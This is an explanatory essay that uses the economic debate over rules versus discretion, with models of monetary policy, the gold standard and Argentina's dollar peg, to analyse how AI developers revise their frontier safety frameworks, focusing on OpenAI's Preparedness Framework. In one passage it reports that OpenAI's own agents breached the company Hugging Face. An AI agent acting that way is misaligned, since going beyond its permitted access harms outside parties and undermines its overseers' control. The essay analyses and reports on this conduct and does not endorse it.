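# Rules versus discretion in public AI safety commitments and the cost of revising them

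## What AI developers promise and why a promise may later be dropped

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's statement of how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and what protections it will have in place before it goes further with a model that has them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares twelve frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

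These documents began as voluntary commitments. A few companies started publishing them on their own initiative, sixteen agreed to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since attached duties to them, but the developers still write and revise the text. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic removed its pause commitment (a promise to stop training or deploying models if the required safeguards are not ready).

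Economists have a long-running debate, known as rules versus discretion, about when rewriting a promise is sensible and when it defeats the point of having made it. A rule is a course of action fixed in advance for a stated condition. Discretion is the freedom to choose whatever action looks best at the time.

### What a framework contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version dated 15 April 2025, is a good example. It addresses "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. For each area it sets two capability thresholds at which it calls for stronger safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical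 threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if the model, connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out the whole process without a human.

OpenAI ties safeguards to each level. Before it releases a model rated High in biology, it requires security controls for the model itself and protections against misuse, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring what users ask for. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be adequate for Critical models, so it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified them.

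OpenAI has fixed in advance what follows from a High rating, but it still has discretion over whether a model gets that rating and whether the safeguards are good enough. Staff write up the test results for a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders, who treat the scores as indications and apply "holistic judgment" to all the evidence. The group makes a recommendation to the CEO, or a person the CEO designates, who makes the final decision. That person also appoints the group's members and may decide without them, although the board can reverse the decision.

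Other frameworks vary in strictness. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it examined, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve contain a passage about updating the document.

### Who may amend the text

The developers that describe a procedure for changes mostly keep the decision in-house:

| Developer | Who decides on a change | Check on that decision |
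| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | Board of directors, on a proposal from the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees |
| OpenAI (version 2) | CEO or a designated person, after the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | The board may reverse it |
| Magic (a start-up building coding models) | Board of directors | Advice from external security and safety advisers |
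| G42 (an Abu Dhabi technology group) | Executive Leadership Committee | Annual external review of the framework |

In the passages that METR collected, no developer gives an outsider a veto over changes to its safety policy. Several developers, such as Meta and Naver, say only that they expect to update their policies.

In the section on Critical models, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level. A reader in 2025 therefore knew that the halting rule, OpenAI's strongest promise, might be reworded before it mattered. This is roughly what happened. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra had neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity.

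### The houses on the flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977), gives the classic account of why a sincere promise may not be kept. Suppose it is best for everyone if nobody builds houses on a certain flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are expensive. People build there because they expect the government to protect them, and then it does.

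In an invented example, a house on the flood plain is worth 20 more to its owner than a house elsewhere, floods will do 100 of damage without a levee, and a levee costs the public 60. Once the house is there, spending 60 to prevent 100 of damage is the right choice, so the government builds the levee. The owner gains 20, the public pays 60, and the country is 40 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government had been unable to build levees, the owner would have built elsewhere, because the loss of 100 would have outweighed the gain of 20.

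In this version the government announces nothing, and people build because they can predict that it will respond sensibly. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan 2003), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, adds a promise. Officials declare that flood victims will get no relief, but people build anyway, and when the river rises and television shows the flooded homes, officials pay full compensation. This is time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best to announce now is no longer the one its author prefers when it must be carried out, although nothing unforeseen has happened. If a government changes course because the river has unexpectedly moved, that is not time inconsistency.

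Kydland and Prescott insist that short-sightedness is not to blame. Their policymaker cares about the public's welfare, understands the economy and considers the entire future at each step. What goes wrong shows up in their two-period model. Let S be the social objective, π₂ the government's action in period 2 (the levee), x₁ what people do in period 1 (build or not) and x₂ what they do in period 2. A government that decides afresh in period 2 takes x₁ as settled and chooses π₂ so that

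∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could fix the whole plan at the start would also count the effect of the expected π₂ on x₁:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

That extra term is the only reason to bind oneself. It is zero, and discretion does just as well, if people's early choices don't depend on what they expect the government to do later or if those choices don't affect S.

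A rule can help without being rigid. Buol and Vaughan mention one that caps flood relief at 10 percent of a property's value before the flood, which lets the government respond within a limit set in advance. Their banking example is closer to a capability threshold. If supervisors may choose whether to close a bank whose capital has fallen below 5 percent of its assets, they will be inclined to leave it open, and bankers who know this will let their capital run down. A trigger that forces supervisors to act removes both temptations. Discretion is still useful when events are hard to predict, because a strict "no bailout" rule would also deny relief to people whose river floods once in a thousand years.

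### Tying one's own hands

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it impossible or costly for someone to break their own promise. An early example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing without following them to his death. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling applied the same idea to dealings with other people. A party to a conflict can gain by giving up options, provided the other side can see that it has done so. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who knows this may decide not to attack. An AI developer might want a binding promise to guard against its own later wishes, as Ulysses does, or to change what others will do, as the army does.

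Both devices work because the person who made the promise can't undo it alone. A framework that its author can amend is less binding. It constrains the developer through its revision cost, meaning the trust, staff, political standing or internal effort the developer loses by changing the text, and any legal penalties it incurs. If that cost is close to zero, the document only states present intentions, which may still be useful to know.

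Commitments that are hard to revise carry a risk of lock-in, in which a developer keeps following a commitment even though the developer and the people it was meant to benefit would now both want it changed. The usual compromise is an escape clause, a stated condition under which a commitment may be relaxed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written one to deal with reckless competitors.

### Temptation, information and rivals

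Developers revise promises for different reasons, which deserve very different reactions. One reason is temptation. The developer has learned nothing new, but when the time comes to keep the promise, it no longer wants to, perhaps because a finished model is earning no money while engineers work on its safeguards. This is the same problem as in the flood plain example, and commitment devices exist to prevent it.

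A developer may also drop a promise because it learns that its plan was wrong, and refusing to revise the plan would lock in the mistake. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it stopped judging safeguards by re-running capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now called flawed. Magic allowed for this kind of change from the start, stating in its policy that it may raise its thresholds if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe.

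The remaining reason for dropping a promise is that it assumed rivals would act likewise, and they didn't. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without protection, holding back prevents less harm, because the marginal risk (the danger a developer's model adds to what rivals' models already create) is smaller. The developer also loses more by holding back, since customers can go to the competitor. Anthropic relied mainly on this argument in 2026. The argument is hard to classify because competition was already well known in 2023. A developer that could foresee the problem could have stated prominently at the outset that its promise depended on rivals, and one that didn't may be suspected of having enjoyed the credit for an unconditional promise.

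Outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart. A developer tempted to drop a promise will naturally cite new evidence or reckless competitors, which is easy to do, and the evidence that would settle the matter is mostly inside the company. OpenAI, for instance, reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes about its test results. Timing doesn't help much either. As a model approaches a threshold, the promise starts to constrain the developer, staff learn the most about whether the threshold makes sense, and competitors are often getting close too. OpenAI's rewrite of August 2026 is consistent with both temptation, since the rule to halt was about to apply, and new information, since it followed a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

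The burden a company accepts when it revises a promise is a better clue to its motives than the timing of the revision. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 percent, and a company that only wanted to make its work easier wouldn't volunteer for that. But the overhead is better evidence about the monitoring than about the wording that will replace the old rule. Good records also help. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, a public archive, keeps the earlier wording of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed, so anyone can compare old with new. Outsiders still have to rely on the company for the reason behind a change.

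A developer can also back out of a commitment without changing its text. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, reports Anthropic's admission that its old policy gave it a motive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. When the measurement leaves room for judgment, keeping a strict rule can make outsiders less informed than openly revising it would.

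### Who has to believe the promise

The extra term in Kydland and Prescott's equation implies that an AI developer gains nothing from others by binding itself to a promise if nobody would act differently on believing it. Binding itself might still protect the developer against its own later weakness, as it did Ulysses. OpenAI writes that it wants the public, governments and its industry peers to be able to trust its adherence to the framework. The trust of employees and investors matters too.

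Rivals' reactions matter most to the safety argument and are the hardest to predict. Williams and Freund say many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they worry that others will now treat its revision as permission to weaken theirs. That suggests rivals respond to example. But a credible promise to stop could also encourage a competitor to speed up and take the developer's customers. Whether a unilateral pause commitment does any good beyond the developer's own models depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured that.

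Regulators have relied on the frameworks directly, using them as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU. Regulators and the public may also rely on them by doing less themselves. A legislator who trusts a company to stop in time has less reason to pass a law that would make it stop, and if the company later drops the promise, the legislator is left without the protection they expected.

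Some testimony suggests that responsible practices help AI developers recruit employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the firms they turned down. He says those firms take much more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the approach but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other firms a false idea of what recruits care about.

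Investors, by contrast, may discourage a promise to pause. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and eleven days later Amodei wrote of "costly delays" from holding models back, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Shareholders who believe a promise to pause will price in the lost sales. Some may value the caution, but the developer can't assume they will.

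### Where the comparison with governments is weak

Kydland and Prescott's result was surprising because the government in their model wants what its citizens want. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the result holds even in a society of identical households, where no interests conflict. An AI company's owners, however, gain from a release while much of the danger falls on other people, and that conflict may be enough to explain a broken promise.

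A government deciding about levees also has no competitor that will build them if it refuses. An AI developer that holds back a model may find that a rival supplies the same capability within months, so competition comes up constantly as a reason to revise AI commitments but hardly figures in the flood-plain example.

Buol and Vaughan suggest that a country could bind itself with a constitutional amendment against flood relief. An AI company has no comparable constraint by default. Its board can approve a new version of a safety commitment, and unless a legislature steps in, nobody outside the company is responsible for enforcing the old one.

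A good reputation can sometimes make a promise credible without an enforcer. Buol and Vaughan imagine a director of flood policy whose word people trust so much that he can make an exception for a freak flood without setting off a building boom. But he earned that trust through earlier floods. People can check a central bank's promise of low inflation, the case economists have studied most, each time new price figures come out. An AI developer crosses a given capability threshold only once, and it may have rewritten its promise by then.

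## Monetary policy: how economists weigh a fixed rule against freedom to respond

Much economic research on central banks' promises builds on the model in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983). In the model, a central bank can raise output for a while by creating more inflation than people expect. People understand this and expect higher inflation from the start, so the bank ends up with high inflation and no extra output.

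### The model in a small version

Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. Output, y, is the distance from its normal level, and ε is a shock, such as a bad harvest, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². Output rises when inflation exceeds expectations:

y = π − πᵉ + ε

The bank tries to minimise the public's loss:

L = π² + (y − 1)²

In this model, inflation does more harm the further it is from zero, and the public would like output to be 1 above normal. Barro and Gordon argue that the public wants higher output because taxes and unemployment benefits can leave people working less than would be best for everyone, so a central bank that wants more output isn't acting against the public's interests. The gain from surprise inflation is linear in their 1983 paper, and the squared term here is closer to their companion paper, *A Positive Theory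 of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981).

The order of events matters. People settle on πᵉ, the shock arrives, and then the bank sees the shock and chooses π. Under discretion the bank takes πᵉ as given and picks the π with the smallest loss, which is where the derivative of L is zero:

2π + 2(π − πᵉ + ε − 1) = 0, so π = (1 + πᵉ − ε)/2.

People can do this calculation too. The shock averages zero, so they expect πᵉ = (1 + πᵉ)/2, which gives πᵉ = 1. Inflation is then 1 − ε/2 and output is ε/2. On average, the country has inflation of 1 and the same normal output it could have had with no inflation. The loss is 2(1 − ε/2)², which averages 2 + σ²/2.

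If the bank binds itself to zero inflation whatever happens, people expect zero, output equals ε, and the average loss is 1 + σ². This removes the useless inflation, but the bank no longer cushions shocks.

The best arrangement is a rule that responds to the shock, π = −ε/2. Inflation averages zero, so people expect zero, and output is ε/2, as under discretion. The average loss is 1 + σ²/2, which is 1 lower than under discretion for any σ². The extra loss under discretion arises because the bank can't make a binding promise.

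If the only choice is between the rigid rule and discretion, the rigid rule is better when 1 + σ² is smaller than 2 + σ²/2, that is, when σ² is below 2. With σ² = 1, the loss is 2 under the rigid rule and 2.5 under discretion. With σ² = 4, the loss is 5 under the rigid rule and 4 under discretion. The temptation is the same in both cases, but larger shocks increase the loss from not responding.

Under the responsive rule, the bank has to let prices fall in a mildly good year, although everyone would be better off that year with zero inflation. Barro and Gordon call this biting the bullet. If the bank kept inflation at zero in good years instead, people would expect inflation above zero on average, and the bank would have less room to help in bad years.

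These losses may be large in practice. Using a standard modern model of the economy, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues estimate in *Monetary Policy without Commitment* that the public is much worse off with a central bank that can't commit than under inflation targeting.

### Breaking a rule at a price

The responsive rule works only if people can see the shock. If the bank alone sees it, the bank can announce a bad shock every year and inflate. One alternative is to make a simple promise that is hard, but not impossible, to break. The economist Susanne Lohmann modeled this in 1992. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but it can dismiss the banker if it accepts a penalty. The penalty is large enough to deter dismissal except when a shock is extreme, and the banker, knowing this, gives way to the government in those cases.

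In the small model, suppose the bank has promised zero inflation and incurs a fixed penalty of 2 if it does anything else. Assume for now that πᵉ is 0. If the bank keeps its promise, the loss is (1 − ε)². If it breaks the promise, its best choice is π = (1 − ε)/2, and the loss before the penalty is (1 − ε)²/2. Breaking the promise therefore reduces the loss by (1 − ε)²/2, which exceeds the penalty when ε is below −1 or above 3. The range is lopsided because the bank wants output to be above normal, so a moderate slump is enough to make it break the promise, but a boom has to be much larger.

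People will notice the pattern, so πᵉ can't stay at 0. Suppose the shocks follow a normal distribution with σ² = 1. The bank then breaks its promise in about 16 percent of years, nearly always by inflating, and average inflation is about 0.2. Once people expect 0.2, output is 0.2 lower in every year in which the bank keeps its promise. Keeping it then does more harm, so the bank breaks it in milder slumps too, and people expect still more inflation. This continues until expected inflation settles at about 0.32 and the bank breaks its promise in one year out of four. A penalty for breaking the promise will therefore be too low if it is based only on the emergencies.

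Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, treat credibility as a matter of degree. In their model, the policymaker makes the best possible plan and then abandons it with a fixed probability that the public knows. Full commitment and full discretion are the two extremes.

### Conservative bankers and ceilings

Another remedy is to appoint a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) shows that the public can gain from this. If the banker gives inflation λ times the public's weight, the same steps as before give average inflation of 1/λ, while output moves by λε/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, average inflation drops from 1 to a third, but output absorbs three quarters of each shock instead of half. As λ grows without limit, the outcome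 approaches that of the rigid rule, which is why Rogoff finds that the ideal weight is large but finite.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes a banker with ordinary preferences and an unusually low inflation target. The target should be below the best inflation rate by the amount of inflation that discretion would add, which makes it −1 in the small model. A banker who aims for −1 carries out the responsive rule exactly. In both schemes, though, the commitment problem moves to whoever appoints the banker, who must not replace the banker or the target when a slump comes.

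Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, study a central bank that has private information about the state of the economy. They find that a legal cap on inflation, with complete freedom below it, is enough, and that elaborate rewards for honest reports are unnecessary. The cap should be tighter when the time inconsistency is worse, and if the problem is bad enough the bank should have no freedom at all.

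Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, reach a similar answer for a person who is saving money. The saver expects to learn relevant information, such as whether they urgently need cash, but also expects to be tempted to spend too much. The best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Halac and Yared apply the same approach to government budgets, where a constitution can't list the right policy for every possible shock.

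The table below gives the average loss under each arrangement in the small model, assuming normally distributed shocks. Each column uses the best setting for the ceiling and for the conservative banker. The best ceiling is about 0.2 when shocks are small and about 1 when they are large.

| Arrangement | σ² = 1 | σ² = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discretion | 2.5 | 4 |
| Zero inflation always | 2 | 5 |
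| Zero inflation, breakable at a cost of 2 that the public bears | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Zero inflation, breakable at a cost of 2 that only the banker bears | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Ceiling on inflation | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Conservative banker | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Rule that responds to the shock | 1.5 | 3 |

The value of the breakable rule depends heavily on who bears the penalty for a breach. If the banker bears it, through embarrassment for example, the breakable rule does better than both the rigid rule and discretion in each column. If the public bears it, the breakable rule does better than only the worse of the two. A penalty that destroys something of value to the public can still be worthwhile. Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* corrects the saving paper on this point and shows that the best plan can include "money burning", a payment that benefits nobody and serves only to make a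 choice less attractive.

### Reputation as the enforcer

A central bank may also keep its promise because it will have to make another one next year. In the small model without shocks, if people expect zero inflation and the bank delivers 0.5, its loss this year falls from 1 to 0.5. If people then lose faith for one year and expect the inflation that discretion produces, next year's loss is 2 instead of 1. The bank gains 0.5 now and loses 1 later, so it will keep its promise if it gives next year's loss at least half the weight of this year's.

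Barro and Gordon's own version is less hopeful. They assume the gain from surprise inflation is proportional to the size of the surprise, which makes the temptation to abandon zero inflation as large as next year's punishment. A bank that discounts the future at all therefore won't keep a promise of zero inflation. The lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is (1 − q)/(1 + q) times the rate under discretion, where q is the weight it puts on next year. That is about 5 percent of the discretionary rate when q = 0.9 and a third of it when q = 0.5. An impatient policymaker does better to make a modest promise and keep it than to announce the ideal one.

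Reputation also can't restrain a central bank if everyone knows when the last period is. The bank will cheat in that period because no punishment can follow. People expect this, so the bank has no reputation to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. The punishment must also last long enough to deter cheating, since a bank that could repair its reputation at once would have nothing to fear. But if people sometimes mistake bad luck for cheating, a punishment that never ends will eventually fall on an honest bank. Stokey adds that reputation breaks down less often when the public can monitor the policy closely.

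### The gold standard and its wartime exception

Under the gold standard, a government fixed the price of gold in its own currency and let people exchange notes for gold at that price. This limited how much money it could print, which gave its lenders some protection against inflation wiping out the debt. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that the leading countries treated this as a rule with an escape clause. In a major war, a government could stop exchanging notes for gold and print the money it needed, and everyone understood that it would return to the old price after the war.

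Britain kept gold at about £3.85 an ounce from 1717 to 1931, with two long interruptions. In February 1797, amid a run on the country banks and fears of a French invasion, the government let the Bank of England stop paying out gold. People expected the suspension to last for months, but it continued until 1821. After the war ended in 1815, payments were due to resume in 1816 and then in 1818, but the Bank obtained a postponement each time. Parliament set a timetable in 1819, and Britain returned to the old gold price despite opposition from farmers and Birmingham manufacturers hurt by falling prices. It returned to that price again in 1925, after the First World War, though this required a painful deflation.

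Bordo and Kydland count the postponements after 1815 as discretion and say that each one weakened the public's belief in a return to gold. The clause allowed for a war and a period of adjustment but set no limit on that period, and the Bank used that omission to delay.

The United States paid for the Civil War partly by issuing greenbacks, notes that could not be exchanged for gold, and politicians fought over them for more than a decade after the war. The 1875 law that set the date for resuming gold payments passed Congress by one vote. Investors still accepted lower interest on bonds that paid in greenbacks than on bonds that paid in gold, so they must have expected the greenback to gain value. The country resumed gold payments in January 1879 at the pre-war price of gold.

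Not every suspension ended this way. France, for example, returned to gold in 1928 with a much cheaper franc. Newby (2009), in *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable Monetary Policy*, reports that 21 countries suspended convertibility 38 times before the Second World War and resumed without devaluing 24 times. Newby also disputes the idea that the return was an automatic part of the rule, because governments often didn't know the date or moved it, and going back was costly and unpopular. A government could therefore default twice, first excusably when war broke out and again by failing to return. In Newby's model, the government returns to gold because the public would otherwise permanently refuse its paper money.

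Several things made suspension credible in Britain. Outsiders could see whether the country was at war, so a treasury short of money could hardly pretend that it was. The promise to return was also exact, because the old price was a number. Britain had kept that price for 80 years before it first used the exception, and it knew it might need to borrow again. Bordo and Kydland suggest that returning to the old price in 1821 helped Britain finance more of the First World War with debt and paper money.

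They also favour keeping such rules simple. A perfect plan would cover many contingencies, but each extra one makes the rule harder to follow and gives the public more reason to doubt that the government means to obey it. If people believe that new information prompted a technical correction, they behave as if the corrected rule had been in place from the start. But if they suspect an excuse, they expect more changes, and even a technical correction makes the government somewhat less credible.

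### Argentina's one-to-one peg

Argentina made a much firmer promise. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in crisis, and its Independent Evaluation Office describes the promise in *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), a review of how the IMF handled the country. After hyperinflation and several failed attempts to stop it, Argentina's Congress passed the Convertibility Law in March 1991. The law tied the currency to the US dollar, at one to one from January 1992, when the new peso arrived. In principle, it also required the central bank to hold foreign reserves against all the money it issued. The government wanted people to believe that it could not undo the link to the dollar.

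Argentina's peg quickly brought inflation down. Prices had risen by 27 percent in February 1991 alone, but by May the monthly rate was 2.8 percent. Annual inflation fell to single digits in 1993, and the economy grew by nearly 6 percent a year on average from 1991 to 1998. The peg also survived a severe test in 1995, when a financial crisis in Mexico spread to Argentina.

Argentina faced several shocks from 1998. Russia defaulted, lenders withdrew from poorer countries, the dollar strengthened, and Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued its currency. Argentina needed to become cheaper for foreigners but couldn't devalue, so the adjustment had to come through falling prices and a long recession. Public debt rose from about 38 percent of national output at the end of 1997 to 62 percent at the end of 2001, and much of it was in foreign currency. In December 2001 the government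 partly froze bank deposits, the president resigned and the country defaulted. It gave up the peg in early January 2002. By the end of that year a dollar cost 3.4 pesos, the economy had shrunk by 11 percent in twelve months and by nearly 20 percent since 1998, and unemployment had passed 20 percent.

Abandoning Argentina's dollar peg was ruinous because people had relied on the promise to keep it. Someone who earned pesos and owed 100 dollars needed 100 pesos to repay the debt before the collapse, and 340 at the end of 2002. As people wrote more contracts in dollars, the peg became more credible because the government had more to lose by abandoning it, but its failure would also do more damage. Britain's suspension of gold payments did much less damage to existing contracts, because lenders still expected to be repaid at the old gold value.

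At least at first, Argentina was not simply locked in to its peg, which was so popular in the 1999 election that the main opposition party also promised to keep it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office blames the crisis on the combination of a rigid exchange rate and weak control of public spending, and thinks that budget surpluses in the 1990s might have let the country withstand the shocks.

Argentina would have had trouble copying Britain's escape clause in 1991, because its government had recently presided over hyperinflation and few people would have trusted it to declare an emergency honestly. Britain could include an exception because it had already earned a reputation. The clearer omission in Argentina was a plan for leaving the peg later. IMF staff didn't raise the subject with the government after Brazil's devaluation, partly because a leak might have started a run on the peso.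 The evaluators recommend that the IMF adopt "stop-loss rules" at the outset of a crisis, meaning criteria for deciding when a strategy has failed and should be replaced.

### What carries over to a safety framework

Comparing σ² with the size of the temptation is useful for AI developers even though nobody can put numbers on it. A rigid promise works well when temptation is strong and there is little to learn, as with publishing test results before a release. It is a poor fit for choosing which tests to run, because researchers keep finding that older tests measure the wrong thing.

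The private-information results apply especially well to AI developers, who hold most of the evidence about their own models. Just as a central bank's rule can cap inflation, a framework could set minimum safeguards that the developer may exceed but never go below, and leave the rest to its judgment. The right minimum depends on how strongly the developer is tempted to weaken its safeguards, and outsiders and executives are likely to disagree about that.

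The gold standard offers a test for escape clauses. Outsiders should be able to see the triggering event, the developer shouldn't be able to cause it, and the text should specify how and when the original commitment returns. A rival's model release is public, but people may disagree about how dangerous the model is. Unlike Argentina, a developer isn't likely to start a bank run by publicly discussing when it would change its framework, so it has less excuse for having no plan.

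The first obstacle to going further is that a developer's owners and the people its models endanger have not agreed on a loss function. Athey and colleagues assume one that society has agreed on, and Barro and Gordon's policymaker shares the preferences of a representative citizen. Until someone decides whose losses count, and by how much, the optimal degree of flexibility is undefined.

AI safety also has no published outcome like the inflation rate. A year without a disaster may mean the safeguards worked, or that nobody tried to get past them. Stokey discusses ease of monitoring as one consideration in a central bank's choice between pegging an exchange rate and setting the growth of the money supply. Developers could likewise promise things outsiders can check, such as an outside audit before each release, though such promises may be only loosely related to safety.

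Only some promises come due repeatedly. Developers release new models every few months, so they can build a record on routine matters like test reports. A promise to halt development may come due only once, which makes it closer to the known last period in Barro and Gordon's reasoning, when there is no later period in which to punish a broken promise.

The averages in the table are also misleading for catastrophes. In Barro and Gordon's model, the public forgives a breach after one period and things carry on as before. Good years can't make up for a release that kills thousands of people, whereas a developer that held a model back too long can usually still release it. This favours a limit that caps risk and leaves the developer free to be more careful. But the developer has to be able to keep to the limit, because Argentina's peg looked sound for years and then failed all at once.

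## OpenAI's 2025 clause on riskier rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, contains no exception for the conduct of other companies. In it, OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk rated "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and to continue developing a model only if that rating was "high" or lower. In Version 2, of April 2025, a short section on marginal risk lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor builds a dangerous model and protects it less well. This is an escape clause like the wartime exception to the gold standard, but triggered by a competitor's behaviour instead of a war.

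### What version 2 changed

In 2023 OpenAI planned to rate every model twice in each area of risk, once without safeguards, in the most dangerous form its testers could produce, and once with them. In version 2 it rates only the model's capability without safeguards. It dropped the labels low and medium, which it said had played no part in its work, and kept High and Critical as thresholds. When a model crosses one of them, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI gives examples of evidence that could support this judgement but sets no limit on the risk that may remain. The old limit of "medium" was also vague, but it had a written definition in each area.

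OpenAI's duties at the High level depend on the area. For cybersecurity, it must have the same security controls and misuse protections as for biology and, before using the model widely inside the company, must also have protection against the model doing harm on its own initiative. For AI self-improvement, it must have only the security controls. The halt at the Critical level applies in all three areas.

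| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Areas OpenAI tests | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | "Medium" or lower after safeguards | At High, safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient |
| Condition for further development | "High" or lower after safeguards | At Critical, sufficient safeguards, and a halt until OpenAI has defined them |
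| Tests on fine-tuned models | Yes, on versions tuned for each kind of misuse | One possible method, depending on who will have access |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on conditions |

Version 2 is stricter in some places and looser in others. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any system could do. In 2025, doing so in many well-defended critical systems was enough. In biology, a model that could help anyone make a known weapon counted as Critical in 2023, so OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk before developing it further. In version 2 the same model is High, and OpenAI can keep developing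 it behind security controls.

In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. The 2023 version rated a model critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, and a high rating was enough to hold up a release. In 2025 OpenAI said it would track only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new since 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and that persuasion did not qualify. It now addresses persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

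In the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to this change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher who asked not to be named thought it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and its harms are less clear-cut than those of a biological weapon. The point about testing is fair, but findings about persuasion can no longer delay a release under the framework, because OpenAI applies its terms of service only after people have the model.

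### Changes that OpenAI left off its list

OpenAI attached a list of twelve key changes to version 2. On the day of publication, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the list failed to mention that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* reproduces his post. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting does not.

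The two texts support him, with some qualification. In 2023 OpenAI said that it would test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. In 2025 it promised to test a version that almost never refuses, and mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what it might do if it planned to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A footnote adds that models OpenAI makes by fine-tuning a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, though allowing customers to fine-tune a model can still trigger a new assessment. OpenAI could therefore still run the 2023 tests, but it no longer firmly promises to, and the nearest entry in the list mentions only "more detail" on its approach.

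OpenAI's list also left out the loss of the promised independent audits, and of a line saying that the CEO would consult the board when choosing the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI called the list "key changes", so it did not claim that the list was complete. Adler was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework at all, which he noted was not strictly required. But a reader who finds one weakened promise missing from the list has reason to doubt the innocent explanations for the other changes, which is the problem Bordo and Kydland described for governments that correct a rule. Few readers will look, however, and a company loses little trust over a change that people don't notice. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the areas the framework covered, sixteen months after OpenAI had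 dropped it.

### The four conditions and who checks them

OpenAI's rival clause applies when another frontier model developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says its own safeguards would then reduce the danger less, and that it could adjust the level of safeguards it requires in that area, subject to four conditions.

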